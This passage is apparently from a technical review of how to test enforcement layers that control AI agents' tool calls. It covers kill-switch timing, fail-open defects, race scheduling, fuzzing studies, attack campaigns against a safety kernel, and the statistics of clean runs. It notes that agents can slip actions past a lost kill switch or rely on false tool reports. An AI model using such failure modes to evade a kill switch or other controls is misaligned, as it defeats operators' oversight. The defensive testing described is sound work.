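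In a follow-up experiment, Xu dropped or delayed the tool's replies. The simpler designs repeated every alert and ticket update, but never a change to a case's status. The tool made that change only if the case still had its old status, so the second request failed. A payment usually has no such protection, so only its identifier can prevent a duplicate.

The full design ran at about one-seventh the speed of a fail-open one. It also marked an action as finished only after storing a record, so when Xu made the record writes fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The trials reused 24 cases on single machines, with a runtime and a target tool built for the study, so they show how the mechanisms behave but not how often these failures occur in practice.

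The identifier check can itself contain a race. If two retries arrive together, the tool may look up the identifier for both, find no earlier payment and pay twice. The tool must therefore record the identifier and claim the right to act in one atomic step. The harness should send overlapping retries to test this. It should also send a retry with the same identifier but a different amount, which the tool should reject.

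### A kill switch tripped during an action

Executing a payment takes several steps, so an operator can trip the kill switch after the layer has checked it but before the payment goes out. The toy layer's invariant forbids any call after the trip. It works while each operation counts as a single step, but once operations overlap, the harness needs to know exactly when the switch takes effect. One practical choice is the moment when the layer confirms to the operator that the switch is on. A payment may still go out between the operator's command and that confirmation, but none may go out afterward. If confirm(s) means that the layer gave this confirmation at step s, the invariant becomes:

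out(t, c) → ¬∃s < t [confirm(s) ∧ ¬∃u (s < u < t ∧ reset(u))]

A layer that never confirmed anything would satisfy this formula, so the test also needs a deadline, such as one second from command to confirmation.

To meet both requirements, the layer can use one lock for tripping the switch and for sending calls to tools. It takes the lock, checks the switch one last time, sends the call to the tool and releases the lock. It shouldn't hold the lock while it reads the policy, because a policy store that hangs would then delay the operator's emergency stop. A harness can test this by making the store hang and tripping the switch during the hang.

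The formula still doesn't cover calls that are already running. For example, a single call might tell a tool to send 500 emails, and the tool may keep sending them after the switch is on. The law gives little guidance on this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but that such requirements rarely specify what this means. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or what to preserve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further by making whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing an agent's effects when necessary.

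For the toy layer, a second invariant could require that the operator is shown a list of every call still running at the confirmation, and that every tool that supports cancellation receives a cancel request within a fixed time. The log should then record each call as completed, canceled or unknown. To check this, the harness needs a slow stand-in email tool that sends its emails one at a time and counts those sent after the cancel request.

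### Controlling the order

To find these defects reliably, the harness has to control the order of the steps. In deterministic simulation, the layer and the stand-ins for everything around it run in one process, and only one operation advances at a time. Each operation pauses whenever it reads storage, sends a message or reads the clock, and the harness uses its random number generator to pick which operation continues.

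The clock and the network are simulated too. When every operation is waiting, the harness moves the clock forward to the next timeout, so a 30-minute approval can expire without a real 30-minute wait. The simulated network holds messages in a list, and the harness can deliver them late, out of order, twice or never. These choices all come from the seed, so the same seed reproduces the same race, and shrinking works without repeated attempts. Runs are no longer repeatable if the layer uses the real clock, starts threads that the harness doesn't control, or calls a library that does either. Adding this control to a finished layer can take a lot of work.

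The harness still needs a rule for choosing the next step. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, introduced one that guarantees a minimum chance of finding a defect. It applies to a program with at most n threads, which are sequences of steps that can run alongside each other, and at most k steps in total. The defect's depth, d, is the smallest number of ordering constraints ("this step before that one") that are enough to trigger it. The scheduler works as follows:

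1. Give each thread a different random priority.
2. Pick d − 1 random step numbers between 1 and k as change points.
3. At every step, run the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something.
4. When a thread executes the step at a change point, lower its priority below all the starting priorities.

Each run then finds a given defect of depth d with a probability of at least

1 / (n k^(d−1)).

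The factor 1/n is the chance that the right thread starts with the lowest priority, and each factor 1/k is the chance that a change point falls on the right step.

The budget race has two threads, one for each payment. If each takes ten steps, n = 2 and k = 20. The race needs two constraints, that the layer reads the balance for A before writing it for B, and reads it for B before writing it for A, so d = 2. For example, A starts with the higher priority and the change point falls right after A's read. The scheduler then runs B to the end before it resumes A, which still has the old balance of 100. The guaranteed chance is 1/(2 × 20), or 1 in 40 per run. The probability that 200 independent runs all miss the race is therefore at most

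(1 − 1/40)^200 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percent. The actual chance per run is at least 1 in 20, because the race also occurs if B starts with the higher priority. It is higher still if other steps lie between the read and the write, since the change point can then fall on any of several steps.

Two threads of ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, but 200 runs are enough because many of those interleavings trigger the same race. If both payments read the balance in their fifth step and write it in their sixth, 63,504 of the interleavings trigger it, or about a third. Even a scheduler that chose the next thread by coin flip at every step would find this race in about a quarter of its runs, more often than priority scheduling does.

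Priority scheduling is much better than flipping a coin at each step when one thread has to get far ahead of another. Suppose a layer starts accepting requests while another thread is still loading the policy, and the defect appears only if a request gets through ten steps before the loader takes its first. The coin would have to pick the request's thread ten times in a row, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Priority scheduling with no change points finds the defect in half of its runs. Since testers don't know the depth of a defect in advance, Burckhardt and colleagues' tool varies d at random.

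In tests on programs with known defects, a million runs under heavy load found none of the three defects of depth 2, while priority scheduling found them in 70, 16 and 0.2 percent of its runs. Priority scheduling also found previously unknown defects in Firefox and Internet Explorer. The tool slowed programs down by a factor of two to three. Lockstep, a small open-source test library for the programming language Elixir, implements the same scheduler and requires a seed for each test.

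The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- n and k are at least as large as the real numbers of threads and steps, and d matches the defect's depth.
- The scheduler controls every step at which threads can affect each other. A processor can also reorder memory operations in ways that no such schedule reproduces.
- The test's inputs can trigger the defect. Two payments of 40 units fit the budget, so no order of their steps would overspend it.
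- The oracle recognizes the violation when it happens.
- Every run makes fresh random choices, independent of the earlier ones.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as programs grow. With five threads and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed chance of finding a defect of depth 2 is 1 in 5,000 per run, so it takes about 23,000 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 1 percent. Testers can keep k small by counting only the steps where threads interact and by testing a few overlapping operations at a time.

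## What randomized tests of enforcement layers have found

No published study appears to have applied chaos fuzzing and ordinary tests to the same agent enforcement layer, with the same effort, and counted the violations each finds. The evidence on how much fuzzing adds is therefore indirect. Some developers have sent generated requests to their own layers, and researchers have fuzzed related security software. Fixed test suites have also found serious defects.

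### A bug on the 188th random case

The closest comparison is a single bug in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), which describes a runtime that decides what agents may do. The runtime's developers used property-based testing, which resembles fuzzing with invariants but doesn't inject faults. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team says such tests help because a developer who doesn't think to test an edge case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either.

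The 188th case was a request to execute a command, which the specification allowed but the runtime refused. One part of the runtime checked for a permission named "compute.exec", but the list of permissions contained only "compute.code.execute". Each part worked correctly by itself. After the developers added the missing name, seven properties each held for more than 10,000 generated cases.

The paper calls this "exactly the class of bug that unit tests miss", which is true of tests that examine each part separately. But a test that sent the command through the whole runtime would have caught the bug, and a loop over every command and trust level would have included this case without any random choices. The bug blocked a command that should have been allowed, so it doesn't show that random tests find forbidden actions that get through.

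Cai and colleagues made a fuller comparison on the Linux proof checker, although they compared randomized testing with code reading instead of unit tests. Each method found bugs that the other missed.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

In June 2026, Dobrin and Chmiel published what may be the largest evaluation of an agent enforcement layer with generated requests. They tested the Unfireable Safety Kernel, which their employer, ARYA Labs, makes. They don't call the work chaos fuzzing. It relies heavily on generated requests but makes little use of injected faults.

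Before an agent's request reaches the kernel, it passes four checkpoints that can each refuse it: the web server, the application's request handling, a gate at each tool, and a fail-closed circuit breaker in the client library. The agent doesn't start if it can't reach the kernel, and it stops acting if the kernel stays unreachable for too long. The kernel writes every action it allows to a signed log. A second signature requires an operator's key that the kernel doesn't hold, so a compromised kernel can't produce a record that outsiders would accept.

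The kernel's entry points are fixed at compile time, so an agent can't make it add one. Rules that have to change during operation are in a separate Python process, where an empty set of patterns for a path means "allow everything". Emptying the set is a privileged operation, but a chaos fuzzer should still check whether the kernel allows everything when the Python process loses its patterns in a crash.

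The first tests accompanied the kernel's move from Python to Rust. A generator with a fixed seed produced 1,000 requests covering areas such as authentication, approvals and misconfiguration. Dobrin and Chmiel gave both versions the same signing key and simulated clock, then compared the signed tokens they returned. The comparison ignored four fields, such as timestamps, and everything else matched for all 1,000 requests. Both versions also rejected 17 kinds of attack with the same error codes and reasons. Because the seed is fixed, every run repeats the same requests, so this is a large regression test and doesn't search for new cases.

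After the move, the team began replaying the whole collection every day against the running kernel and its policy process, over a real network connection. The first run found nine differences that an earlier check had missed. That check used only a sample of the requests and ran before developers merged new code. The differences involved malformed requests, repeated registrations, the order of checks, the reasons given for refusals, and the decisions themselves. Some were errors in the Rust code, while others could be outdated expectations in the test. The paper doesn't count each kind or state whether any difference let a forbidden action through.

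Sampling could explain the misses. If the earlier check had picked a random tenth of the requests, and each difference showed up in only one request, it would have missed any particular difference 90 percent of the time and all nine nearly 40 percent of the time. But the daily run also used the live connection, and some differences may appear only there, so even a full run before merging might have missed them. The size of the collection is also unclear, because the paper gives 1,000 requests for the move to Rust but later describes the full collection as "now grown to 570".

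The kernel also has more than 80 fixed robustness tests. In six of them, which resemble fault injection, the kernel returns a server error, times out, can't be reached or sends a response with a forged signature, and the test checks that the calling program never treats the failure as approval.

The largest campaign tested the kernel as the guard of ARYA's world model, a program that proposes and applies changes to its own components. Dobrin and Chmiel ran it on a replica of the production system, in four stages:

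| Stage | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision function in one process | 100 authorization round-trips | No bypass |
| Clean virtual machine | 102 round-trips | No bypass |
| Full application with the compiled Rust kernel | 6,038 round-trips | No bypass |
| Adversary that tries to rewrite the safety-critical core | 1,000 self-modifications | All 704 attempts on the core refused, 296 harmless changes allowed |

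The first three stages totaled 6,240 round-trips. There were eight kinds of attack, including forged operator orders, replayed orders, substituted keys and attempts to act while the kill switch was on. In the third stage, a genuine operator order had the expected effect, while 3,015 forged ones did not. Once the kill switch was on, the kernel rejected even the genuine order.

After the 1,000 self-modifications, Dobrin and Chmiel turned on the kill switch and the adversary tried 300 more. The kernel rejected them all, including 91 harmless ones. Testers could then turn the switch off and check that a harmless change succeeds, to rule out the possibility that the kernel had stopped working.

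None of the eight kinds of attack makes a component around the kernel fail. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of their variety, because the 6,240 round-trips average 780 per kind, and many may have followed the same path through the code. Dobrin and Chmiel assumed, but did not test, that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key or alter the policy process's environment.

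Outsiders can rerun the comparison and robustness tests from the public code, but not the containment run, because its results come from the records of a larger system that included the kernel. Dobrin and Chmiel had not yet hired an external red team to attack the system. They also leave open how it behaves under overload. In a brief test, the Rust version performed worse with 100 simultaneous requests. They have a proof of the circuit breaker's decision rule, but they haven't confirmed that the breaker still receives correct information under heavy load about whether the kernel is reachable. A harness could test this by flooding the kernel with requests while delaying its replies.

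### Injecting faults into a browser sandbox

The clearest success for combining fault injection with fuzzing comes from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, rather than from agent software. V8's sandbox keeps most of the objects that a web page can use in a separate region of memory. Google assumes that an attacker may already control everything in that region, so the sandbox works only if the engine's trusted code is careful with every value it reads from there.

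*Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* tested that assumption with a coverage-guided tool called SbxBrk, which changes values in the untrusted region just before trusted code reads them. The researchers compared it with a version of Fuzzilli, Google's JavaScript fuzzer, that they had modified to also write to the untrusted region. They ran each tool ten times for three days, with 384 parallel workers. SbxBrk found six security bugs and the modified Fuzzilli found one, which was among the six.

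The researchers acknowledge that the modified Fuzzilli they compared with SbxBrk was not sophisticated. Longer runs of SbxBrk brought its total to 19 bugs, of which Google has fixed 17 and marked two as duplicates. (The paper's text mentions 10 bugs beyond the first six, but its list contains 13.)

SbxBrk found no security bugs in the same time without coverage guidance. It also found none when it injected faults from the moment the engine started. Trusted code reads from the untrusted region almost 194,000 times before the first line of the test program runs, so the fuzzer got stuck in startup and rarely tested anything later. A harness for an enforcement layer could have the same problem, so most runs should inject faults only after the layer has started, and a separate group of runs should test startup.

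Bugs similar to several of these could occur in an enforcement layer. In one, a sorting function reads an array's length, then reads its size again to reserve memory for a copy. If the array shrinks between the two reads, the function reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use defect, and a layer would have the same problem if it read a payment's amount once to check the budget and again to send the money. At least four bugs occurred because the code didn't handle values outside an expected list. A layer could fail in the same way if its policy engine returned something other than "allow" or "refuse".

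Another bug depended on how the compiler translated the code. It appeared in an unoptimized build, and the researchers expected it to disappear in an optimized one. Testers should therefore run at least some tests on the exact build they deploy.

V8's sandbox resembles an enforcement layer because in both, trusted code has to handle input from a party assumed to be hostile. But the sandbox's job is to prevent code from corrupting memory outside its own region. It doesn't check whether a payment was approved or track a budget. SbxBrk's oracle looks for memory corruption, which ordinary Python or Rust code mostly can't cause. The injected faults simulate an attacker's interference rather than a lost connection or a full disk. Both tools in the comparison generate random tests, so the study doesn't show what a good set of unit tests would have found. Its results support injecting faults where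 trusted code reads untrusted data, but they don't predict how many violations such tests would find in an agent's enforcement layer.

### Which AI code sandboxes get continuous fuzzing

Operators often run the code that agents write in a sandbox, which limits the damage the code can do once the enforcement layer has allowed it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, looked for public evidence of fuzzing in the engines behind five sandbox products and in the Linux kernel they run on.

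| Engine | Product in the study | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor | Continuous, with a public dashboard |
| Linux kernel | Runs beneath all five | Continuous, with a public dashboard |
| Cloud Hypervisor | arrakis | 18 fuzz targets, which the project compiles after each proposed change but doesn't run |
| runc | daytona | Two fuzz targets, run by the outside service OSS-Fuzz |
| Firecracker | e2b | None, only a build option that helps outside fuzzers |
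| libkrun | microsandbox | None |

In 2026, Cloud Hypervisor's developers fixed a memory error in its virtual disk code that might have let a program escape the sandbox. One of the project's 18 fuzz targets covered this code, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that it could have reached the fault. But the project only compiled the target without running it, and a manual security audit found the bug. Running the target might have found it earlier, although nobody has tested this.

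The study traced five published vulnerabilities in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and found no fuzzer credited in the public records, so it doesn't show that fuzzing found many vulnerabilities in these products. Those records are a biased sample, because a bug that a fuzzer finds early may never get a public vulnerability number. Companies may also run private fuzzers that don't appear in public code. libkrun has no published vulnerabilities and no public fuzzer, so there is almost no evidence about how many bugs remain in it.

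These programs mostly look for crashes and memory errors. Even a continuously fuzzed sandbox may run a script that the agent had no approval to run, because the enforcement layer, not the sandbox, checks approvals.

### What fixed tests find

Hand-written tests can also find serious gaps. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) tested an enforcement layer called Shield with 280 individually specified attacks and 50 legitimate actions. The attacks included planted instructions, disguised commands and attempts against Shield itself. The harness sent the tool calls directly to Shield, without a language model.

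The first tests showed that the policy had no rules against reading several kinds of sensitive files, including credential files, the system's user account list and the agent's own internal files. Fokou added rules for these files, along with 17 patterns for dangerous shell commands. In its default setting, the layer then blocked 277 of the 280 attacks (98.9 percent) and none of the 50 legitimate actions. A stricter setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 36 percent of the legitimate actions. Because Fokou had improved the policy on the same attacks, the 98.9 percent rate doesn't predict how the layer would handle new ones.

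A random generator might have missed these gaps. It would seldom produce the path of a credentials file unless somebody had put that path in its grammar, and the oracle would also need a rule that the file was off limits. A security engineer knows which files attackers look for and can list them. A fuzzer can then try variations, such as different spellings of the path or a permitted link that points to the file.

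Fokou also ran the attacks through three language models, all of which refused to propose the harmful calls, even with the enforcement layer switched off. A system with no enforcement would therefore have scored perfectly on tests of the whole agent.

Fixed tests can cover faults and races as well. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a gateway for agents' tool calls and a test that sends it 32 simultaneous calls with the same single-use permission. The gateway allowed one and refused the other 31. In another test, a stand-in for the tool carried out an action and then returned an error. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused a second attempt, even though it had a new request identifier. These tests cover two hard problems for an enforcement layer, but someone had to know about each problem before writing a test for it.

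*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that another authorization gateway passed all 58 of its tests, which cover signatures, session checks, policy decisions and log tampering. The result confirms the behavior its developers chose to check, but it doesn't indicate how many defects random testing would still find.

Software can also generate useful tests without a long random run. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), a tool called HarnessTester wrote tests for 100 functions in each agent program studied. The researchers inspected the failures by hand and confirmed 122 bugs. Of these, 88 were new, and the programs' developers have confirmed 69 of the new ones. The bugs were in the general software around the model, not specifically in enforcement layers, but at least one affected a safety feature. The code that removes secrets missed one nested inside a tool call's arguments and left it in the saved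 history.

The strongest case for simple tests comes from distributed systems. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five systems, including Cassandra, HBase and Redis. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error but handled it incorrectly.

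Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. In 35 percent, the mistake was trivial, such as an error handler that did nothing or contained only a note to finish it later. In the other 23 percent, it was specific to the system, but running every line of the error handler once would have revealed it. The fail-open version of the toy layer's "execute" operation has the same kind of defect, and a unit test that makes the policy store time out would find it.

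The study's results also support testing sequences of events. Of the 198 failures, 77 percent needed more than one input event, and the order usually mattered. Unit tests could also reproduce 77 percent of the failures, but only after someone had identified which events to include.

### What random search adds to good unit tests

The toy layer gives a rough estimate of when random tests become worthwhile. It has ten operations, and its dependency table lists 22 faults, such as a policy-store timeout or a full disk. Testing each operation once with each fault takes 10 × 22 = 220 tests, which a developer can write as one short loop with no random choices. This loop would expose many of the simple mistakes that Yuan and colleagues describe, provided each test also checks what reached the tool.

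Sequences of four operations with one fault during one of them produce 10⁴ × 4 × 22 = 880,000 cases. A harness that uses a simulated clock and completes 1,000 runs a second can try them all in about 15 minutes. Sequences of eight operations produce 10⁸ × 8 × 22 = 17.6 billion cases, which would take about 204 days. Different amounts, a second fault or overlapping operations would add many more. The harness can then run only a sample, and choosing it at random avoids limiting it to combinations the developer already suspects.

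A random sample of sequences can still find a defect such as the lost kill switch, because many sequences trigger it, while a unit test checks only the sequence its author wrote.

Random search therefore adds most when the developer has stated the right rule but hasn't thought of the combination of requests, faults and timing that breaks it. It adds little when the rule itself is missing, as in the gaps that Fokou found. The 220 simple tests should come first because they are quick to run and each failure immediately identifies the operation and the fault. Developers who start with long random runs will have to shrink each failing run to discover that many of the violations come from the same simple mistakes.

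## How much a run without violations shows

After developers fix the failures their tests found, they have a run without violations, such as the 6,240 attempts on Dobrin and Chmiel's safety kernel that produced no bypass. They can use that number to calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the layer fails, but the limit applies only to attempts like those in the test.

### The rule of three

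Suppose that each trial violates an invariant with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that N trials all pass is then (1 − p)^N. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If the true violation rate were above 3/N, more than 95 percent of campaigns of N tests would have found a violation. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or about 2.996, rounded up.

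If 6,240 trials produce no violations, the 95 percent upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/6,240, or 480 per million. At that rate, almost five violations could occur a day if agents made 10,000 such attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a violation, which a harness that completes 1,000 trials a second can run in 50 minutes.

N has to count independent trials. The steps of one run share approvals, spending and the kill switch, so a thousand runs of 50 steps give an N of 1,000, not 50,000, and the limit is 0.3 percent per run. Pooling different kinds of attack can also make a result look stronger than it is. If the safety kernel is weak against only one of the eight kinds, only the 780 or so attempts of that kind could have revealed the weakness, and the limit for that kind is about 0.38 percent.

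### From test requests to real ones

A layer receives a different mix of requests in real use than in testing. Reliability engineers call the real mix the operational profile. Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's payments go to recipients with accented names, and that the layer fails to match such names against its list of forbidden recipients. If the generator uses only unaccented letters, the harness can run forever without a violation, even though the rule doesn't work for 2 percent of real payments.

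Testers could draw their requests from records of real use, but research offers little to start from. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that controlled evaluations were common, while evidence from sustained operation was more limited. A realistic mix of requests is also bad at finding defects. If operators trip the kill switch once a month, tests that follow real use would almost never include the trip and restart that exposed the toy layer's lost kill switch. It makes sense to run one campaign that overuses rare operations to find defects, and another that follows real use to estimate the violation rate.

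If all the requests go to one running layer and something trips the kill switch at request 100, the layer refuses every later request, and those refusals all test the same state. Starting every run with a fresh layer keeps the runs independent, but a real layer may run for months. Runs of 50 steps will never reveal a defect that appears when the log reaches 100,000 entries.

The biggest gap is between a generator and an agent looking for a way through. Even an agent that guesses at random can keep trying, and at 480 successes per million attempts, it has an even chance of at least one success after about 1,440 attempts. An agent that learns from refusals does better. A random generator rarely triggers the toy layer's kill-switch failure, but an agent that keeps retrying its approved payment after the switch trips will always get it through at the next restart.

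### Estimating whether the next run will show something new

The runs themselves contain information about what the generator hasn't reached yet. Suppose the harness groups runs by behavior, for example by the sequence of states the layer went through. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, gives the chance that the next run shows a new behavior:

number of behaviors seen exactly once / N.

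If 30 behaviors have each occurred exactly once in 10,000 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new behavior is about 0.3 percent, or one in 333. The estimate works because 30 of the 10,000 runs showed a behavior that none of the other 9,999 did, so a run picked at random has a 0.3 percent chance of being one of them.

Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a biologist's search for new species. It applies the estimate to residual risk, the chance that the next input triggers a bug that testing has not yet found. If no run has violated an invariant so far, the first violation would be a new behavior, so the next run can't be more likely to violate an invariant than to show new behavior. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses the estimate this way for campaigns that found no vulnerabilities.

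In the example, the rule of three gives a tighter limit on violations, 0.03 percent, but the Good-Turing estimate of 0.3 percent is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it shows that the generator still regularly produces new behavior. An estimate near zero would mean only that this generator is unlikely to produce much more. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. For an enforcement layer, testers should define behavior by states as well as code, because the lost kill switch involves no new branches.

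The simple formula goes wrong when one run reveals many new things at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program whose 100th run enters a rarely used part of the code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21 for new code. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which is three out of 100, so the estimate is 3 percent.

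In a 24-hour test of the font library FreeType, the fuzzer reached 425 code elements exactly once each, all of them in just 59 runs. When it then generated as many inputs again as in the whole test, 58 of them reached new code. Counting runs therefore gave an almost exact estimate of this number, while counting elements gave one seven times too high. But most new code contains no bug, and in four programs with known bugs, even counting runs overestimated the chance of finding a bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350.

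Those errors are on the safe side, but with coverage guidance the estimate can understate the risk. Each input that the fuzzer adds to its pool changes what it generates next, so earlier runs no longer represent later ones. Lee and Böhme tested a published correction that uses only the runs since the last addition. On all eight programs, the corrected estimate of the chance of reaching new code was at least 100 times too low. A tester can avoid this problem by running a separate campaign after the guided search, using a generator that never changes, and calculating the estimate from that campaign alone.

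All these figures apply to a search like the tester's own. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explicitly limits the estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer.

### The rising cost of the next defect

If a run triggers defect i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of defects found after n runs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n].

Suppose a layer has four defects, which appear on average once in every 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs respectively. Each defect then takes about ten times as many runs to find as the one before. A developer who has found the first three after 1,000 runs has done only a tenth of the runs needed, on average, to find the fourth.

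Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that multiplying the number of inputs by a constant factor added only a constant number of new discoveries, or fewer, across almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same bugs again would be much faster with more machines. Bugs that took one machine almost six hours would take 512 machines less than a minute. They calculated this by rescaling the discovery times from one machine and assuming no overhead, so the real time would be longer. For an enforcement layer, repeating a search after every code change can therefore be practical even when extending the search is not.

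The paper describes an imaginary case in which Google increases its fuzzing a hundredfold, to 2.5 million machines, and finds five new critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer needs another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more. The paper puts the chance of finding a new bug with only twice Google's machines at about 15 percent or less. That is hard to reconcile with its own rule, because five bugs per hundredfold increase works out to about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

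A quiet period doesn't prove that a search is nearly finished. Coverage of the program libxml2, for example, began to grow faster again late in a fuzzing campaign. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes work on "fuzz blockers", obstacles in a program that can make coverage level off while there is still code to reach.

Other search methods may also keep finding defects after a fuzzer stops finding them. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery rate as a falling power of time, with exponents of 2 to 4 for simple mutation fuzzers and about 0.4 for the people in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting bugs. When a search has run ten times as long, its discovery rate falls to 1 percent of the earlier rate with an exponent of 2, but only to about 40 percent with an exponent of 0.4. A team whose fuzzer has stopped finding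 violations may therefore gain more from a human attacker or a different generator than from running the same fuzzer on more machines.

How long to continue also depends on how much extra fuzzing it takes to find another vulnerability. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several strategies for assigning extra sessions to projects that fuzz their code continuously. Each vulnerability found took about 92 to 180 extra sessions, depending on the strategy.

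### Very low failure rates

Aviation regulators typically want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software. Models that extrapolate from how reliability improves as developers fix bugs also require too much testing.

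Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly because a clean record supports only modest predictions. If every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next m trials are all clean after N clean ones is (N + 1)/(N + m + 1). For m = N this is almost exactly one half, so 6,240 clean trials give only about even odds that the next 6,240 will all be clean.

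Putting two enforcement layers in a row reduces the testing needed only if the layers are known to fail independently. If each misses one attack in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same attack only once in a million. Testing each layer 3,000 times would then replace three million trials of the pair. But layers that share a dependency or a mistake will often fail together. Ruling this out by testing means showing that joint failures occur less than once in a million trials, which takes three million trials again. Butler and Finelli made this objection to programs that combine several separately written versions, because experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

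An enforcement layer is faster to test than a flight computer. With a simulated clock, a harness that completes 1,000 short runs a second can finish three billion in about 35 days. This makes the testing time manageable, but the runs still come from the generator's mix of requests rather than from real use.

### Planting defects and measuring coverage

A clean result is worthless if the harness could not have found a defect. The most direct check is to plant known defects in copies of the layer, one per copy, and count how many the fuzzer finds. For the toy layer, a tester could start with these:

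| Planted defect | What the harness must produce to find it |
|---|---|
| The layer doesn't save the kill switch to disk | A restart after a trip while an approved call is waiting |
| A policy-store timeout counts as "allow" | A timeout while the layer checks a call that passes every other check |
| The budget check and the charge are separate steps | Two overlapping payments that together exceed the budget |
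| The layer releases a call before logging it | A crash between the release and the log entry |
| A retry gets a new identifier | A lost reply, a retry, and a count of payments at the stand-in |

Each miss helps locate a weakness in the harness. If the fuzzer misses only the budget defect, for example, the harness probably runs its operations one at a time. Running the ordinary unit tests on the same copies would also show which defects the fuzzer catches that the tests miss.

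A program can generate more planted defects by making small changes to the code, such as replacing "≤" with "<". Testers call this mutation analysis, although it changes the layer's code and not its inputs. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that it gives the best estimate of the defects left after testing. This assumes that tests that detect small changes will also detect larger faults. The number of undetected changes can rank one test campaign against another, but it isn't a count of the real defects that remain. Some changes also have no effect on behavior, for instance when a later check repeats the removed one, so a person has to review the undetected changes.

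Small samples limit this method too. If the fuzzer finds all 20 of 20 planted defects, it could still miss up to 14 percent of similar defects, according to the exact form of the rule of three at 95 percent confidence. People also plant the kinds of defects they already know about, which may be easier to find than defects nobody has thought of.

Coverage measures can reveal parts of the layer that the runs never tested. Code coverage shows, for example, an error handler that never ran. State coverage counts the situations in which each operation occurred. In the toy layer, a call can be pending, approved, successful, failed, unknown or canceled. The kill switch can be on or off, and the policy can allow the tool or not. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 situations and, with ten operations, 240 combinations, although some of them can't occur. Fault coverage counts how many of the 220 pairs of an operation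 and a fault occurred. The planted defects are still necessary, because coverage doesn't test the oracle.

When measuring fault coverage, the harness should count only faults that reached the enforcement layer. A scheduled policy-store timeout has no effect if the layer uses a cached policy instead of contacting the store. The wrapper around the store should therefore record when it delivered each fault and which operation was waiting for the reply.

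### What SSCBench measured

Even a delivered fault may not test the intended claim. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in agents, not enforcement layers, by giving false information to five models working on airline and retail tasks. In one type of fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation when it hasn't. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it may have ignored contrary evidence or may never have seen any, depending on whether it looked at the reservation again first.

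Across all types of fault, 1,189 of 1,191 injections took effect. The main analysis included 141 runs with the false flight confirmation, and the agent relied on it in 101 of them. The agent had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs; it saw the reservation afterward in 27 and never saw it in 57. All 101 runs show false information spreading, but only the 17 can support the claim that agents rely on it despite contrary evidence.

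The overall rate can therefore mislead anyone comparing models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false confirmation in all 30 of its runs but never saw the real reservation, so these results can't show whether it would have ignored that evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false confirmation once. The behavior also depended on small details of the setup. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again, the number of runs in which the agent relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

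The same problem arises when a harness tests whether a layer fails closed. Suppose the harness schedules a policy-store timeout in 1,000 runs, and the layer never wrongly releases a call. In 300 of those runs, the layer used a cached policy, and in another 600 it would have refused the call anyway, for example because no operator had approved it. Only the remaining 100 runs could have exposed a fail-open defect, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

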